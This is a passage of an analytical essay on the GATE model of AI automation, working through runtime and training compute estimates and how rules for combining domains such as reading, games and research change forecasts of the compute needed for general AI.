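Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025), in *GATE*, model how AI automation would affect the economy. They place all the tasks people do for a living on a line from the easiest to automate, at position 0, to the hardest, at position 1. The compute needed to run an AI that replaces one worker for a year rises along the line:

runtime compute per year = 10^(15 + 9 × position)

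The lower end comes from recognising printed characters, one of the first tasks that computers took over. A small network uses about a million FLOP per character, or roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP a year at 20 characters a second. The upper end comes from the brain, which performs about 3 × 10²² FLOP a year at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. *GATE* raises this to 10²⁴ because AI will probably be less efficient than the brain. The hardest tasks therefore take nine orders of magnitude more runtime compute than the easiest, with a plausible range of seven to eleven.

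These are inference figures, and *GATE* sets the training figures separately. It takes 10³⁶·⁵ FLOP for training an AI that can do every task, an estimate based on Cotra's report. It assumes that computers can already do 10% of tasks and that further automation begins at about 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Between those two points, the share of tasks that AI can do rises evenly with the logarithm of training compute. The position of a task on the line then gives both figures:

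| Position | Runtime compute per worker per year (FLOP) | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 × 10¹⁵ | 4 × 10³⁰ |
| 0.55 | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 3 × 10³³ |
| 1 | 10²⁴ | 3 × 10³⁶ |

Over this part of the line, runtime compute rises by about eight orders of magnitude and training compute by about six. A calculation from model size could give a very different result. If harder tasks needed more runtime compute only because they needed larger models, and training data grew in proportion to model size, training compute would grow as the square of runtime compute, or by about 16 orders of magnitude. If harder tasks only needed the same model to run for longer, training compute wouldn't rise at all. *GATE*'s figure of six lies between these two results, but it comes from assumptions about the pace of automation, not from measurements of the tasks.

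A developer can also trade off training compute against runtime compute. In *GATE*, a model with a tenth of the training that a task requires can still do it with 100 times the runtime compute. This works until the model has only about 1/300 of the required training. In Jones's experiments with Hex, making up for a tenfold cut in training took only about 15 times the search.

A gap between games and language would appear in *GATE* as a distance between two points on the line. *GATE* has no separate domains, and it doesn't distinguish mental from manual work, a simplification its developers acknowledge. It also assumes that an AI system trained with enough compute for a hard task can do every easier one. Grok 4's weak chess shows that this assumption can fail when developers spend the compute on other things.

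### Combining three domains

Suppose general AI has to cover reading, games and scientific research, and training a separate system for each takes 10²³, 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP, respectively. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the estimate depends on the rule for combining domains.

If training for research also teaches the other two domains, as *GATE* assumes, the total is the compute needed for the hardest domain. If nothing carries over between domains, the total is the sum of what each one needs. If the domains share a broad pretraining stage, the total is that stage plus whatever each domain still needs. The table assumes 10²⁵ FLOP of pretraining, after which each domain takes a fixed share of the compute it would need from scratch.

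| Rule | Calculation | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest domain | 10²⁷ | 1.00 × 10²⁷ |
| Sum | 10²³ + 10²⁵ + 10²⁷ | 1.01 × 10²⁷ |
| Pretraining, then 10% for each domain | 10²⁵ + 10²² + 10²⁴ + 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Pretraining, then 1% for each domain | 10²⁵ + 10²¹ + 10²³ + 10²⁵ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ |

The sum across domains is only 1% more than the hardest domain needs, because that domain accounts for nearly all of the total. The sum is much larger only when many domains need similar amounts, as in the theory that each takes up about a tenth of the brain. Shared pretraining can make a far bigger difference, since with additions of 1%, the total is one-fiftieth of what the hardest domain would need by itself.

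That saving depends almost entirely on how much pretraining reduces the compute needed for research. If pretraining cut the compute for reading and games to 1% but left the compute for research unchanged, the total would still be about 10²⁷ FLOP.

### When a gap between games and language matters

In this example, games need 100 times as much compute as reading. If games needed only 10²³ FLOP, the same as reading, the total would hardly change under any of the rules, because research needs far more than either.

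Now suppose that games are the hardest domain, at 10²⁷ FLOP, and research needs 10²⁵. Removing the gap between games and reading then has a large effect under two of the rules:

| Rule | Total falls by, if research is hardest | Total falls by, if games are hardest |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest domain | Nothing | A factor of 100 |
| Sum | 1% | A factor of 99 |
| Pretraining, then 1% for each domain | 0.5% | A factor of 2 |

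A gap therefore affects the total compute estimate most when games, or skills that only games train, are the most demanding part of general AI and pretraining on other material helps little with them. Even then, the total doesn't change by the full factor of 10,000, because research becomes the hardest domain once games need little compute.

The gap matters more when a forecaster uses games as an analogy for general AI than when games are only one part of the estimate. For his milestone, Carey applies the amount of experience used to learn Go to everything, so if that amount is wrong by a factor of 100, the whole estimate is wrong by the same factor. To justify the analogy, the forecaster would need evidence that learning to do research, for example, resembles learning Go more than it resembles learning to read.

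Uncertainty also raises an estimate based on the hardest domain. Suppose three domains each have a median requirement of 10²⁵ FLOP, with independent errors of about an order of magnitude. One of the three will probably turn out harder than expected, so the median for the hardest is about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With ten such domains, it is about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A forecast based only on language would miss this increase, even if language is no easier than the other domains on average.

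For AI that transforms the economy, the hardest domain may matter less than the share of work AI still can't do. *GATE* models tasks as complements, so more of one can't fully make up for a shortage of another. In one of its examples, unlimited labour on a third of all tasks raises the total output of labour only 2.25 times. If AI could do everything that can be learned from text but nothing that must be learned by acting, the work it couldn't do would limit growth. The compute needed to automate that work would then affect the forecast, even if language tasks needed far less.
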